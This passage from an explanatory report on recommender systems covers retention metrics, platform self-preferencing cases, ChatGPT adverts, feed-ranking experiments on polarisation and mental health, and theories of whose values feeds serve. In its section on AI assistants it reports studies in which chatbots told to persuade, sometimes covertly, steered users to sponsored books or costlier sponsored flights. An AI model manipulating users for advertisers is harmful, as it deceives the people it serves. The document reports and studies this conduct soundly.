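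Companies also have to wait months to see the full effect of extra adverts. Pandora, an American music service, varied the number of adverts for nearly 35 million listeners over 21 months. Researchers found that extra adverts reduced listening about three times as much by the end as they had after one month. A team that runs its A/B tests for two or three weeks will miss most of such a drop in listening.

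A deeper problem with retention is that it rules out feeds that are worse than staying away but gives little indication of which remaining feed is best. In the two-selves model, the user in the table keeps coming back at every value of p up to 0.8, whether a session is worth 4 or almost nothing. Competition would help if people could easily move to a better feed, but they often stay where their friends are. In a 2023 study, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave TikTok for four weeks. But they wanted an average of $59 to leave on their own, so TikTok would count most of them as retained users.

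Retention over a year or more is a better objective than clicks or minutes spent, and companies have sometimes given up short-term revenue for it. But retention doesn't show whether a user is satisfied or stuck.

### Selling positions and favouring one's own products

In all these cases, revenue affects the ranking through predictions of what users will do. A company can also build its commercial interests directly into the ranking.

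The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), a decision of 23 July, found that Google Search ranks the services of Google's parent company, Alphabet, more favourably than similar services from other firms. The decision covers price comparison, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, forbids this favouritism. Alphabet had argued that the changes it made by March 2024 were enough to comply. The Commission fined Alphabet, ordered it to stop, and provided for further payments if it doesn't. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports that the EU fined Google €890 million that day.

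The law forbids the unequal treatment itself, so the Commission did not have to show that searchers got worse results. Many of them may like having a table of flights at the top of the page.

Amazon sells its own brands on the marketplace it runs. Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay used a browser extension to collect real shoppers' search results, and found in 2023 that Amazon ranked its own brands above otherwise similar products. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one other sellers get by paying for a sponsored position, so in this study advertising affected rankings more than Amazon's favouring of its own brands did.

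When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in September 2023, it complained of both practices, but the case now centres on a different use of position. Several sellers often offer the same item, but only one gets the Buy Box, the panel with the main purchase button. According to an FTC filing described in *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), Amazon has since 2015 disqualified offers from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price elsewhere. A seller who offers a discount on another site therefore risks losing sales on Amazon, and may decide to charge the higher price everywhere. The FTC and the states suing with it say Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, while Amazon says the rules are about customer trust. If the FTC is right, part of the harm falls on people who never shop at Amazon, and studying Amazon's search results would not reveal it.

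The court has not ruled on these claims. Judge John Chun is due to hear the case without a jury in Seattle from 29 March 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides disagree about keeping that date, because a California judge has called the January start of another trial unrealistic. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* reports on a separate suit, in which the FTC and 22 states allege that Amazon manipulated the prices of adverts on its site and so overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion.

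Spotify sells exposure without charging upfront. Under Discovery Mode, which it announced in 2020, a label or artist picks songs for the recommender to favour in settings such as radio and autoplay, and Spotify keeps 30% of the royalties those songs earn there. A song then needs about 43% more streams in those settings to earn as much as before (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). An artist who joins early may well get them, but if every artist joined, none would have an advantage and all would earn 30% less on those streams.

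A subscriber sued Spotify in November 2025, alleging that it marketed playlists as personal while letting commercial deals shape them, a modern form of payola (secret payment for airplay). In April 2026 a federal judge sent the dispute to private arbitration and dismissed the class claims because the subscriber had accepted terms that required this. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true (Levine, 2026, *Spotify Payola Class Action*). The subscriber's lawyers estimated her actual losses at $5 to $21, so few people are likely to pursue such a claim alone.

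### Adverts in AI assistants

AI assistants now recommend products, and some carry adverts. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, for logged-in adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. In early December, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualized advertising revenue had reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Growth has been very fast, though a rate measured after a shopping peak is a poor guide to a whole year's revenue.

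In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that adverts do not influence answers and are labelled and shown separately from them. It says the software matches adverts to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past responses to adverts. When several advertisers matched, the original rule was to show the most relevant first. By October, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a language model was interpreting the conversation and an auction was part of the selection. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the system that picks adverts runs separately from the one that writes replies.

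That separation matters a great deal, judging by an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) with 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Each participant chose a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would take one 20% of the time.

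| How the sponsored books were promoted | Share choosing one |
|---|---|
| Higher placement in search results | 22.4% |
| First place in the chatbot's list, neutral description | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Position alone had little effect, and the difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. Persuasion nearly tripled the rate. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference, which counts against relying on disclosure. When the chatbot hid its purpose, it persuaded fewer people, but only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

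Participants in the persuasion groups were about as likely as the others to keep their book rather than swap it for a dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points. So most people didn't feel badly cheated, but the stakes were low, and the sponsored books were no worse than the rest because the researchers had chosen them at random. Real sponsors may pay for promotion because their product is more expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models, after mild encouragement from their operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper's own tests on twelve models found that asking for a table of the options was an easy defence for the user.

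If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT's answers are not like those of the persuading chatbot in either study, but its adverts can now lead users to a chatbot like that. *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September 2026. A person who clicks an advert can go on to talk with an agent that a business sponsors. Those users will know who is paying, but the participants who saw the warning and the labels knew that too, and more than half of them still chose a sponsored book.

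## What do ranking choices do to the people who use a feed?

Ranking changes what people see. Any effect on what they believe or how they feel is much harder to establish, because the ranking also responds to what they click on. If angry people see a lot of angry posts, the posts may have made them angry, or they may have been angry already and clicked on posts that matched their mood. Randomised experiments, like the A/B tests that companies run, can separate these explanations.

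Many of these experiments measure affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards supporters of the other party rather than disagreement about policy. People typically rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers also express effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.1 SD would typically move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile.

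### Switching ranking off

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a time-ordered feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). More than 20,000 consenting adults took part on each platform, and Meta's researchers worked with outside academics on the study.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that users given a time-ordered feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in affective polarisation, views on issues, knowledge of the election or turnout. Two related Facebook experiments also found no effect on polarisation. One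 hid all reshared posts, and the other cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the ranked feed had changed during the experiment. Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to slow the spread of false claims about election fraud. In a separate Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that came from untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

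Guess and colleagues found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the time-ordered one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and had applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have shown only about 22% less (0.59 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the changes covered only part of the period. Meta stopped demoting posts with voter-fraud keywords on 30 November, for example, more than three weeks before the experiment ended. According to Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, the public has descriptions of only twelve of the 63 emergency changes, from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write.

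Guess and colleagues stand by their results. The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also weakens the finding on attitudes, because for part of the study the comparison was between a chronological feed and a milder ranking than Facebook normally used.

### Switching ranking on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without the company's help, which was possible because X users in 2023 could choose between a ranked feed and a time-ordered one. The researchers paid active American users to stay on one feed or the other, assigned at random, for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the time-ordered feed beforehand, so the researchers could test what happened when people switched ranking on, which the Meta study had not done.

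| Share of users who | Stayed on time order | Switched to ranking | Stayed on ranking | Switched to time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning ranking on shifted people's views of policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations overall, while turning it off had no significant effect on those views. Neither change affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation.

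The content of the ranked feed is part of the explanation. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of it, against 14.6% of the time-ordered feed, and posts from news organisations made up 11.3%, against 26.7%. People who switched to ranking also began to follow conservative activists and kept following them. After the seven weeks, a time-ordered feed for these users would have contained a share of posts from conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off therefore does not undo its effects, because the time-ordered feed now draws on accounts that the algorithm introduced.

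In the table, the opinions of people who had used ranking all along are closer to those of people who had just switched to it than to those of people who stayed on time order. We would expect this if ranking had already shifted the first group's views, but the groups also differed in age and education and had chosen different feeds to begin with. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for the measured differences. They could not rule out unmeasured ones, such as a stronger desire for control among people who seek out a time-ordered feed.

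The results for switching the ranking on come from about 1,200 people, and those for followed accounts come from 556. The shift in opinion seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. These findings are about X in 2023, under one owner's preferences, and a ranking that favoured liberal posts might well have shifted opinion the other way.

### Do people want what ranking picks?

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, without being told which set each tweet came from.

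Users judged that the ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other party (0.24 SD) than the newest tweets did. They also felt worse about the other party after reading the ranked tweets (0.17 SD). They liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall (0.06 SD), but liked the political ones less (0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets at least, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

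Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, largely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own party fell, while hostility towards the other party stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for might therefore make their feeds more pleasant but also more one-sided. However, the simulation could only choose from about twenty tweets, and a platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from opponents that people would be glad to read.

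The study captured reactions to single tweets, and nobody knows how long those reactions lasted. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. A 2025 paper, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, reports controlled experiments in which personalisation combined with a reward for engagement led people to more extreme material. These experiments, too, are better evidence about what people choose to read than about what they come to believe.

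### Moving hostile posts down

Switching to a time-ordered feed changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) changed only one, using a browser extension that reordered X's feed as it loaded. A language model scored political posts on eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Before the intervention, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

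In the experiment, held in the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans used X with its normal ranking for three days and then with the new one for seven. One group's extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so they saw 91% fewer of them than their controls. A day after the experiment, they rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer, but plausible values range from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the effect could be very small. Another group saw 23% more hostile posts and rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder.

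Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4 in short surveys within the feed. These effects had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment detected no change in how often people liked or reshared posts, or in the time they spent on X.

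*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects persist over a longer period and on other platforms. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds together on desktop computers. The study randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Some alternatives gave a higher rank to posts that showed compassion or reasoning, or that supporters of both parties would probably value. One added news from reliable outlets.

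On average, the five changes reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. The two most effective changes were adding news (0.044 SD) and ranking constructive posts higher and insults and outrage lower (0.042 SD). The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

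The fall of 0.027 SD could be due to chance. It passes the usual 5% test, but the researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the ten had changed and they were independent, at least one would still pass about 40% of the time. All five alternatives had estimated effects in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers compared them all with the same control group. Piccardi and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they had found a similar effect with different participants.

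People do not necessarily enjoy a less hostile feed more. With the new rankings, they spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), mainly because of the added news and a ranking that showed posts challenging political stereotypes.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Piccardi and colleagues tested a different change from the Meta study, so the two results are easier to reconcile than an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre España suggests. That reaction describes their work as a direct challenge to the Meta study. In the Meta study, putting Facebook posts in time order reduced incivility but increased material from untrustworthy sources, and any effects of these two changes on polarisation may have offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues removed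 almost all of one kind of post and left the rest of the feed unchanged.

The outcomes also differ. Gauthier and colleagues, like the Meta study, found that choosing between ranking and time order had no detectable effect on hostility between parties. Opinions about particular events, such as a war or a criminal investigation, did shift on X, and these are probably easier to change over a summer than decades-old feelings about a party.

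Some apparent disagreements may just be noise. In a simple comparison of two groups of 10,000 people, chance can easily produce a difference of almost 0.03 SD. Asking the same people before and after reduces the noise, but a large study could still miss an effect as small as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. A finding of "no significant effect" on Facebook therefore doesn't rule out a small one.

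Everyone in the Meta study also started with a ranked feed, which may have influenced whom they followed for years. If the effects of ranking persist on Facebook, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X, three months of a chronological feed would be a weak test of what ranking had done. The best test would randomly assign new users to a ranked or chronological feed from their first day, and only a platform can easily do that.

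None of these experiments shows what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. People who post would then have a reason to change what they write, as the Polish party did after Facebook's change in 2018. The effect on a whole debate can also differ from the effect on the individuals in it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a time-ordered feed would make political debate less segregated, because users would spread their attention more evenly over the political figures they already follow. This could happen even if no individual became less hostile. The estimate comes from a reanalysis of how people engage with those figures, not from a randomised change to a whole platform.

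### Distressing content and mental health

Randomised evidence on how ranking affects wellbeing is limited and mostly shows no effect. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in life satisfaction after seven weeks, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found none in wellbeing after several months. The anger and sadness that Piccardi and colleagues measured were short-lived.

All of these studies were of adults, and they report averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a ranking lowered the wellbeing of one user in a hundred by one standard deviation (SD) and did not affect the rest. The average would fall by only 0.01 SD, probably too little for any of these experiments to detect.

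The evidence about using social media at all is firmer. In the same project as the time-order study, economists recruited about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users and paid a random subset to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025 that leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.04, compared with people who left for only a week. But people who leave Facebook also give up messages from friends, notifications and time on the platform, so the benefit can't be attributed to the loss of ranking alone. Switching feeds doesn't perfectly isolate ranking either. *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making* (2026), which asked Chinese students to avoid personalised feeds for 14 days, points out that these feeds come bundled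 with autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications.

Some legal content, such as posts about extreme dieting, self-harm or despair, may also be harmless to see once but harmful in quantity. A moderator may reasonably leave up any one of these posts. But a ranker that learns from what holds people's attention can show one user dozens of them, and no rule about individual posts would prevent that.

Experiments do show that some of this content can affect people. The review *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* covers 22 experimental and quasi-experimental studies of TikTok videos. Participants were typically less satisfied with their bodies after watching videos of workouts or thin dancers than after watching other videos. Two articles found that symptoms of eating disorders worsened after people watched videos about eating. The researchers picked the videos in these studies, so the results show the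 effects of content, not ranking. One of the two eating-disorder articles also found that people with more disordered eating at the start engaged more with restrictive-eating videos nine weeks later. So the causation probably runs in both directions, and a recommender that responds to engagement could reinforce the cycle.

Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and examined what Instagram had shown them, according to the Oman Observer. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes the internal document. For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of what they saw was close to eating-disorder content, such as posts that passed judgement on body types, compared with 3.3% for the others. Instagram's rules did not ban this material.

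The difference is large, but it is a correlation. Meta's researchers stressed, as Reuters also reported, that they had not shown that Instagram made anyone feel worse. Teenagers who already disliked their bodies may have lingered on such posts, and the ranking may have responded by showing them more. Even then, the company would have a problem, because its software would be showing the most of this material to the people least able to cope with it.

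Audits with test accounts suggest that TikTok's feed responds this way. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), accounts that engaged with mental health videos soon had feeds full of them, including material about self-harm, even if they had begun by searching for help. Test accounts can't show how such a feed affects a person's mental health. For *'Falling down the rabbit hole'* (2025), Parnell, Hunt and colleagues interviewed 17 young people in Britain with experience of disordered eating about what such a feed is like. The interviews illustrate the worry but can't show how common the experience is, or how these people would have fared with a different feed.

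In 2022 a London coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that online content had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. Of the 16,300 posts she saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months, about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Walker found that platforms' algorithms had selected some of the material without her requesting it. His findings rest on inquest evidence about one person, so they can't be used to estimate how often ranking contributes to such harm.

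The evidence lacks a study that randomly assigns vulnerable teenagers to different rankings and follows their health for months. Without one, the claim that repeated exposure through ranking causes lasting harm is plausible but depends on combining separate findings about feeds, videos and people.

### What this evidence can support

There is decent evidence that X's ranking influenced some users' politics on some questions in 2023. That evidence does not support blaming ranking for the long rise in hostility between American parties. It also does not show that X's owners intended the effect, since a system that rewards engagement could favour conservative activists without anyone deciding that it should.

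Meta's defenders have a similar problem. According to Jackson, the company has pointed to the 2020 studies as evidence that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume. The time-order study found that switching ranking off for three months did not measurably change the attitudes of adults who were used to it, but this does not show that ranking had never affected them.

In the experiments, several less hostile rankings reduced use by less than half a minute per person per day, at least on desktop computers, so a platform can't easily claim that such rankings are commercially impossible. It could reasonably reply that users reported slightly worse experiences, and that nobody had asked it to improve their feelings about the other political party.

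The evidence is too weak to show that ranking made a particular teenager ill by promoting distressing content, but a duty to investigate requires much less proof than a claim for damages. Meta knew that unhappy teenagers were seeing three times as much of this content as other teenagers. The company could show less of it to a random half of the unhappy teenagers and measure whether they felt better, which would raise fewer ethical problems than showing anyone more. Outside researchers can hardly run that test, because their browser extensions don't work in the phone apps where most people use social media.

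## Whose values should a recommender serve?

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding reliable news to people's feeds slightly reduced hostility between parties, but people enjoyed those feeds slightly less. We can't determine from the experiment whether the feeds were better, because that depends on whose values count. A company could go by what users do or by what they say they want on reflection. It could also consider the people whose work it ranks, the needs of a democratic public, or its owner's wishes.

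### What users do

The case for basing recommendations on behaviour is that people know their own lives better than a company does, and that their clicks often reflect what they want more accurately than their survey answers do. Someone who says they want documentaries but watches cookery shows every night may just be saying what sounds respectable.

In economics, revealed preferences are the preferences people show through their choices. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts them with considered preferences, which are what people would choose with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. The two differ when people keep scrolling through a feed even though they regret it, as in the two-selves model.

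A defender of revealed preference can reply that the company should count more behaviour over a longer period, including mutes and cancellations. That would help with lapses of self-control, but not if the recommender has changed the preferences it measures. Hildebrandt, in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, argues that recommenders favour lucrative preferences and so help to produce the preferences they are supposed to detect. For example, a music service might mostly play a new listener the genre that earns it the most. If the listener likes that genre a year later, the data will seem to confirm that the service predicted their taste correctly.

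Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, conclude that recommenders lack a coherent justification based on satisfying preferences. This seems right about a feed that somebody scrolls for an hour, but it is less convincing about a shopper comparing two kettles, who already knows roughly what they need a kettle to do.

### What users say on reflection

Asking people what they want avoids some of these problems, but *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) points out that people can't reliably state their preferences even in simple settings. They often don't know the catalogue well enough to have settled preferences, and form them partly by using the recommender.

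One reply is to ask people about their meta-preferences, or what they want to want. If a listener wants to learn to like jazz, a recommender that changes their taste is doing what they asked. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) opposes a blanket ban on recommenders changing preferences, since users often consent to it. But the consent has to be fairly specific, because a listener who agrees to hear some jazz hasn't agreed to whatever keeps them listening.

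Considered preferences are probably the best guide to a user's own interests. But a user can reflect carefully without thinking about other people's interests.

### What creators and other people are owed

*Beyond Personalization* (2019) argues that recommenders serve several goals, and that academic research leaves most of them out by looking only at the user. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) also considers the artists and authors whose work a system ranks and the people an item is about, such as a community in a news story.

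Creators can ask for a fair chance at an audience, even though nobody has a right to one. One objection is that users would abandon a recommender that ignored their interests, but giving creators a fair chance sometimes makes very little difference to users. Suppose listeners like song A 51% of the time and song B 50% of the time, and the top place brings 1,000 plays a day while second place brings 400. Ranking by predicted liking puts A on top every day. If the songs alternated in the top place, B's average would rise from 400 plays a day to 700, while the number of plays that listeners liked would fall only from 710 to 707.

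When listeners like one song much more than another, promoting the less-liked song leaves them worse off. Ekstrand and colleagues offer no general formula for this trade-off and say the right balance depends on the application.

### The charge of paternalism

If clicks are a poor guide, somebody has to decide what would be better for users, and that person's right to do so is open to question. Deciding for users can be paternalistic, meaning that it overrides or steers their choices for their own good. An engineer who demotes celebrity gossip because the engineer thinks users deserve better is replacing their taste with the engineer's own. The engineer has never met these users and may be wrong about millions of them.

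A company that maximises clicks to sell adverts avoids paternalism only in the narrow sense that it isn't acting for its users' good. It has still decided, without asking them, to go by what they click on rather than what they would later say they wanted. People object to paternalism largely because they dislike others deciding for them, and they have at least as much reason to object when a company decides for its own benefit.

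A company has to decide what to show, so it doesn't insult users by caring about what is good for them. A librarian who puts a good book on the display table hasn't overridden anyone's choice, because readers can walk past it. Steering becomes objectionable when the company hides it, makes it hard to refuse or ignores what people say they want. An app that shows less gossip because the user asked for less is following an instruction. An app that shows less by default, tells users and lets them turn this off is mildly paternalistic, and most people could probably live with that. An app that secretly shows less and ignores requests for more is hard to defend, even when the company is right about what is good for people.

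A default can still be harmful even if users can change it. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Pluralism of News and Information in Curation and Indexing Algorithms* (2023) notes that many users never change their settings. A company therefore needs evidence that most users would endorse the default if they thought about it, and the simplest way to get that evidence is to ask a sample of them.

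Some steering is meant to benefit people other than the user. A platform that demotes harassment protects the person harassed, and if seeing more news makes a reader less hostile, much of the benefit goes to other citizens. Such steering isn't paternalistic, so the company has to defend a view of what people owe one another, which is harder than defending a view of what is good for the user.

### One feed under four theories of democracy

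In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) uses democratic theory to ask what a news feed should provide, and finds that different theories call for different kinds of diversity.

Suppose parliament is debating a cap on rents, and a reader who mostly follows football opens a news app. The app has four articles to rank: a match report; an explainer on the parties' plans and how to respond to the public consultation; a calm debate between a landlord, a tenant and an economist; and an angry first-person account by a migrant cleaner facing eviction. Under the four theories, the app might rank them like this.

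| Place | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match report | Explainer | Debate | Cleaner's account |
| 2 | Explainer | Cleaner's account | Explainer | Debate |
| 3 | Debate | Debate | Cleaner's account | Explainer |
| 4 | Cleaner's account | Match report | Match report | Match report |

In liberal theory, individual freedom comes first and citizens have few duties beyond casting an informed vote. Diversity means catering to varied interests, so a reader who prefers football sees it first, though an explainer might move up before an election. Helberger's liberal recommender also protects privacy and lets users understand and change how it chooses. Liberal theory therefore does not justify every feed that follows clicks.

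Under participatory theory, citizens should take an active part in public life. On this view, a recommender should show everyone the same main topics, at a level of difficulty that suits each person, and represent the main political views in proportion. Some emotion is welcome if it moves people to act.

Under deliberative theory, people form their views by testing them against other people's, so the feed should give competing views equal space and present them in a measured tone. Personalisation can help by using a reader's beliefs to find arguments they haven't considered.

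Critical theorists suspect that calm, balanced debate favours people who already have power. They therefore promote marginalised voices and accept anger and provocation as ways of being heard.

Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, turn these differences into measurements. One of them compares the share of each opinion in a feed with a target share. The participatory target copies the mix in the available articles, the deliberative target gives every opinion the same share, and the critical target inverts the mix. (The inversion below makes each share proportional to one divided by the original.)

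| Opinion | Available articles | Participatory target | Deliberative target | Critical target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the cap | 60% | 60% | 33% | 11% |
| Against the cap | 30% | 30% | 33% | 22% |
| Abolish private renting | 10% | 10% | 33% | 67% |

The distance between a feed and its target is the sum, over all opinions, of t × ln(t/f), where t is the target share and f is the share in the feed. A perfect match scores 0. A feed with the same mix of opinions as the available articles would score 0 on the participatory target, 0.24 on the deliberative one and 1.01 on the critical one, so a newsroom can't call its feed diverse without saying which theory it means.

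Inverting the shares, as in the last column, also has a weakness, because it promotes a rare opinion whether powerful people have shut it out or hardly anyone finds it convincing. Vrijenhoek and colleagues separately measure how often people from minority groups appear in the feed, but they acknowledge that a mention can be hostile.

Helberger's approach also implies that filter bubbles, in which people mostly see what they already agree with or care about, can be good or bad depending on the theory of democracy. They are bad for deliberation, but a liberal might welcome a bubble that helps an expert deepen their expertise. Under participatory or critical theory, a bubble might give marginalised people a place to find the confidence to speak publicly.

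The main objection to all this is that supporters of democracy disagree about what it requires. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that the debate draws mostly on liberal and deliberative theories and often ignores agonism, which treats political conflict as permanent and legitimate. Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider none of their four models of democracy inherently better than the others and leave the choice to each media company. Leaving it to the company makes sense for a newspaper with a known mission or a public broadcaster with a public mandate, but for a platform that dominates its market, it comes close to letting the owner decide.

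### Does editorial freedom settle it?

There is a good argument for letting owners decide. A newspaper's owner can put what they like on the front page, and a religious publisher can run a religious feed. This freedom gives readers a range of publications and keeps governments out of editorial decisions. Readers who dislike the result can go elsewhere.

Leaving the law aside, we can defend an editor's right to bury a story and still think it was wrong to bury it. The argument also depends on there being a range of publications. Helberger points out that even liberal theory, the most sympathetic to recommenders, treats concentrated power over opinion as a serious threat. A handful of companies now curate much of the world's news. A feed is also harder to judge than a front page, because users can't see what their neighbours were shown.

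The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* that we need a separate theory of communicative justice, because theories of free expression were not designed to guide a company that must shape communication and distribute attention.

Owners may reply that taking this power from them would give it to somebody worse, probably a government. This is a serious argument against some remedies, but it doesn't show that the owner's preferences deserve to prevail. The Forum on Information and Democracy suggests separating the hosting of content from its curation, so that users could choose among competing recommenders. The default would be either a non-personalised recommender or one picked at random. A random default would spread the power more widely, but some users would get a bad recommender by chance.

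### Letting affected people help decide

Ekstrand and colleagues want the people a recommender affects to help design it. This approach, participatory design, grew out of efforts by Scandinavian trade unions to give workers a say over technology in their workplaces. Participation ranges from consultation, where designers ask for opinions, to co-production, where participants have an equal say over the system's goals and whether to launch it.

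Designers usually draw up the first list of people to invite, then ask the early participants who is missing. Sometimes an affected group starts the project itself. For example, a collective of artists might start one to help clients find their work.

Ekstrand and colleagues suggest settling conflicts by arranging goals in a hierarchy, provided that the participants draw it up themselves. If musicians want equal exposure and listeners want their favourites, both might accept the more basic goal of helping people find new music they like, and judge proposals by that. A hierarchy won't help if the participants disagree about the most basic goal.

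HERMES, a project at the Slovak research institute KInIT, tried a version of this with an online retailer. Kompan (2026) explains in *D2.1 Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS* that the team sorted groups by how much the recommender affected them and how much influence they had over its design. The team then deliberately recruited people with a lot at stake and little influence. Participants rated 31 values from one to five, and the team held separate three-hour workshops for the company, outsiders and developers.

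Stray and colleagues compiled the 31 values from earlier lists and a workshop of about 40 people, almost all based in the United States. They added ideas from African philosophy and feminist ethics to offset this bias, and HERMES participants could raise other values. Still, whoever writes the starting list influences the discussion.

According to KInIT's *Project HERMES*, business people emphasised the organisation's goals, outsiders emphasised wellbeing and effects on society, and developers preferred values they could turn into technical features.

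The result was a checklist of 23 requirements, such as letting users edit what the system has recorded about them. Kompan tried it on two other companies. Booking.com met six requirements and lacked eight, and the Slovak bookseller Martinus met five and lacked eleven. Kompan marked the rest "N/A", explaining that some require inside knowledge. For both companies, these included the bans on profiling from sensitive information and on paid recommendations that conflict with users' interests. The checklist therefore did not show whether either company was doing these things, which a company would have the most reason to hide.

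Organizations can also use consultation to look accountable while changing nothing, which critics call "participation-washing". The HERMES researchers went beyond collecting opinions by having participants validate the checklist. But one workshop per group falls far short of co-production, and the researchers, not the groups, combined the results. Kompan does not report whether the retailer changed its recommender.

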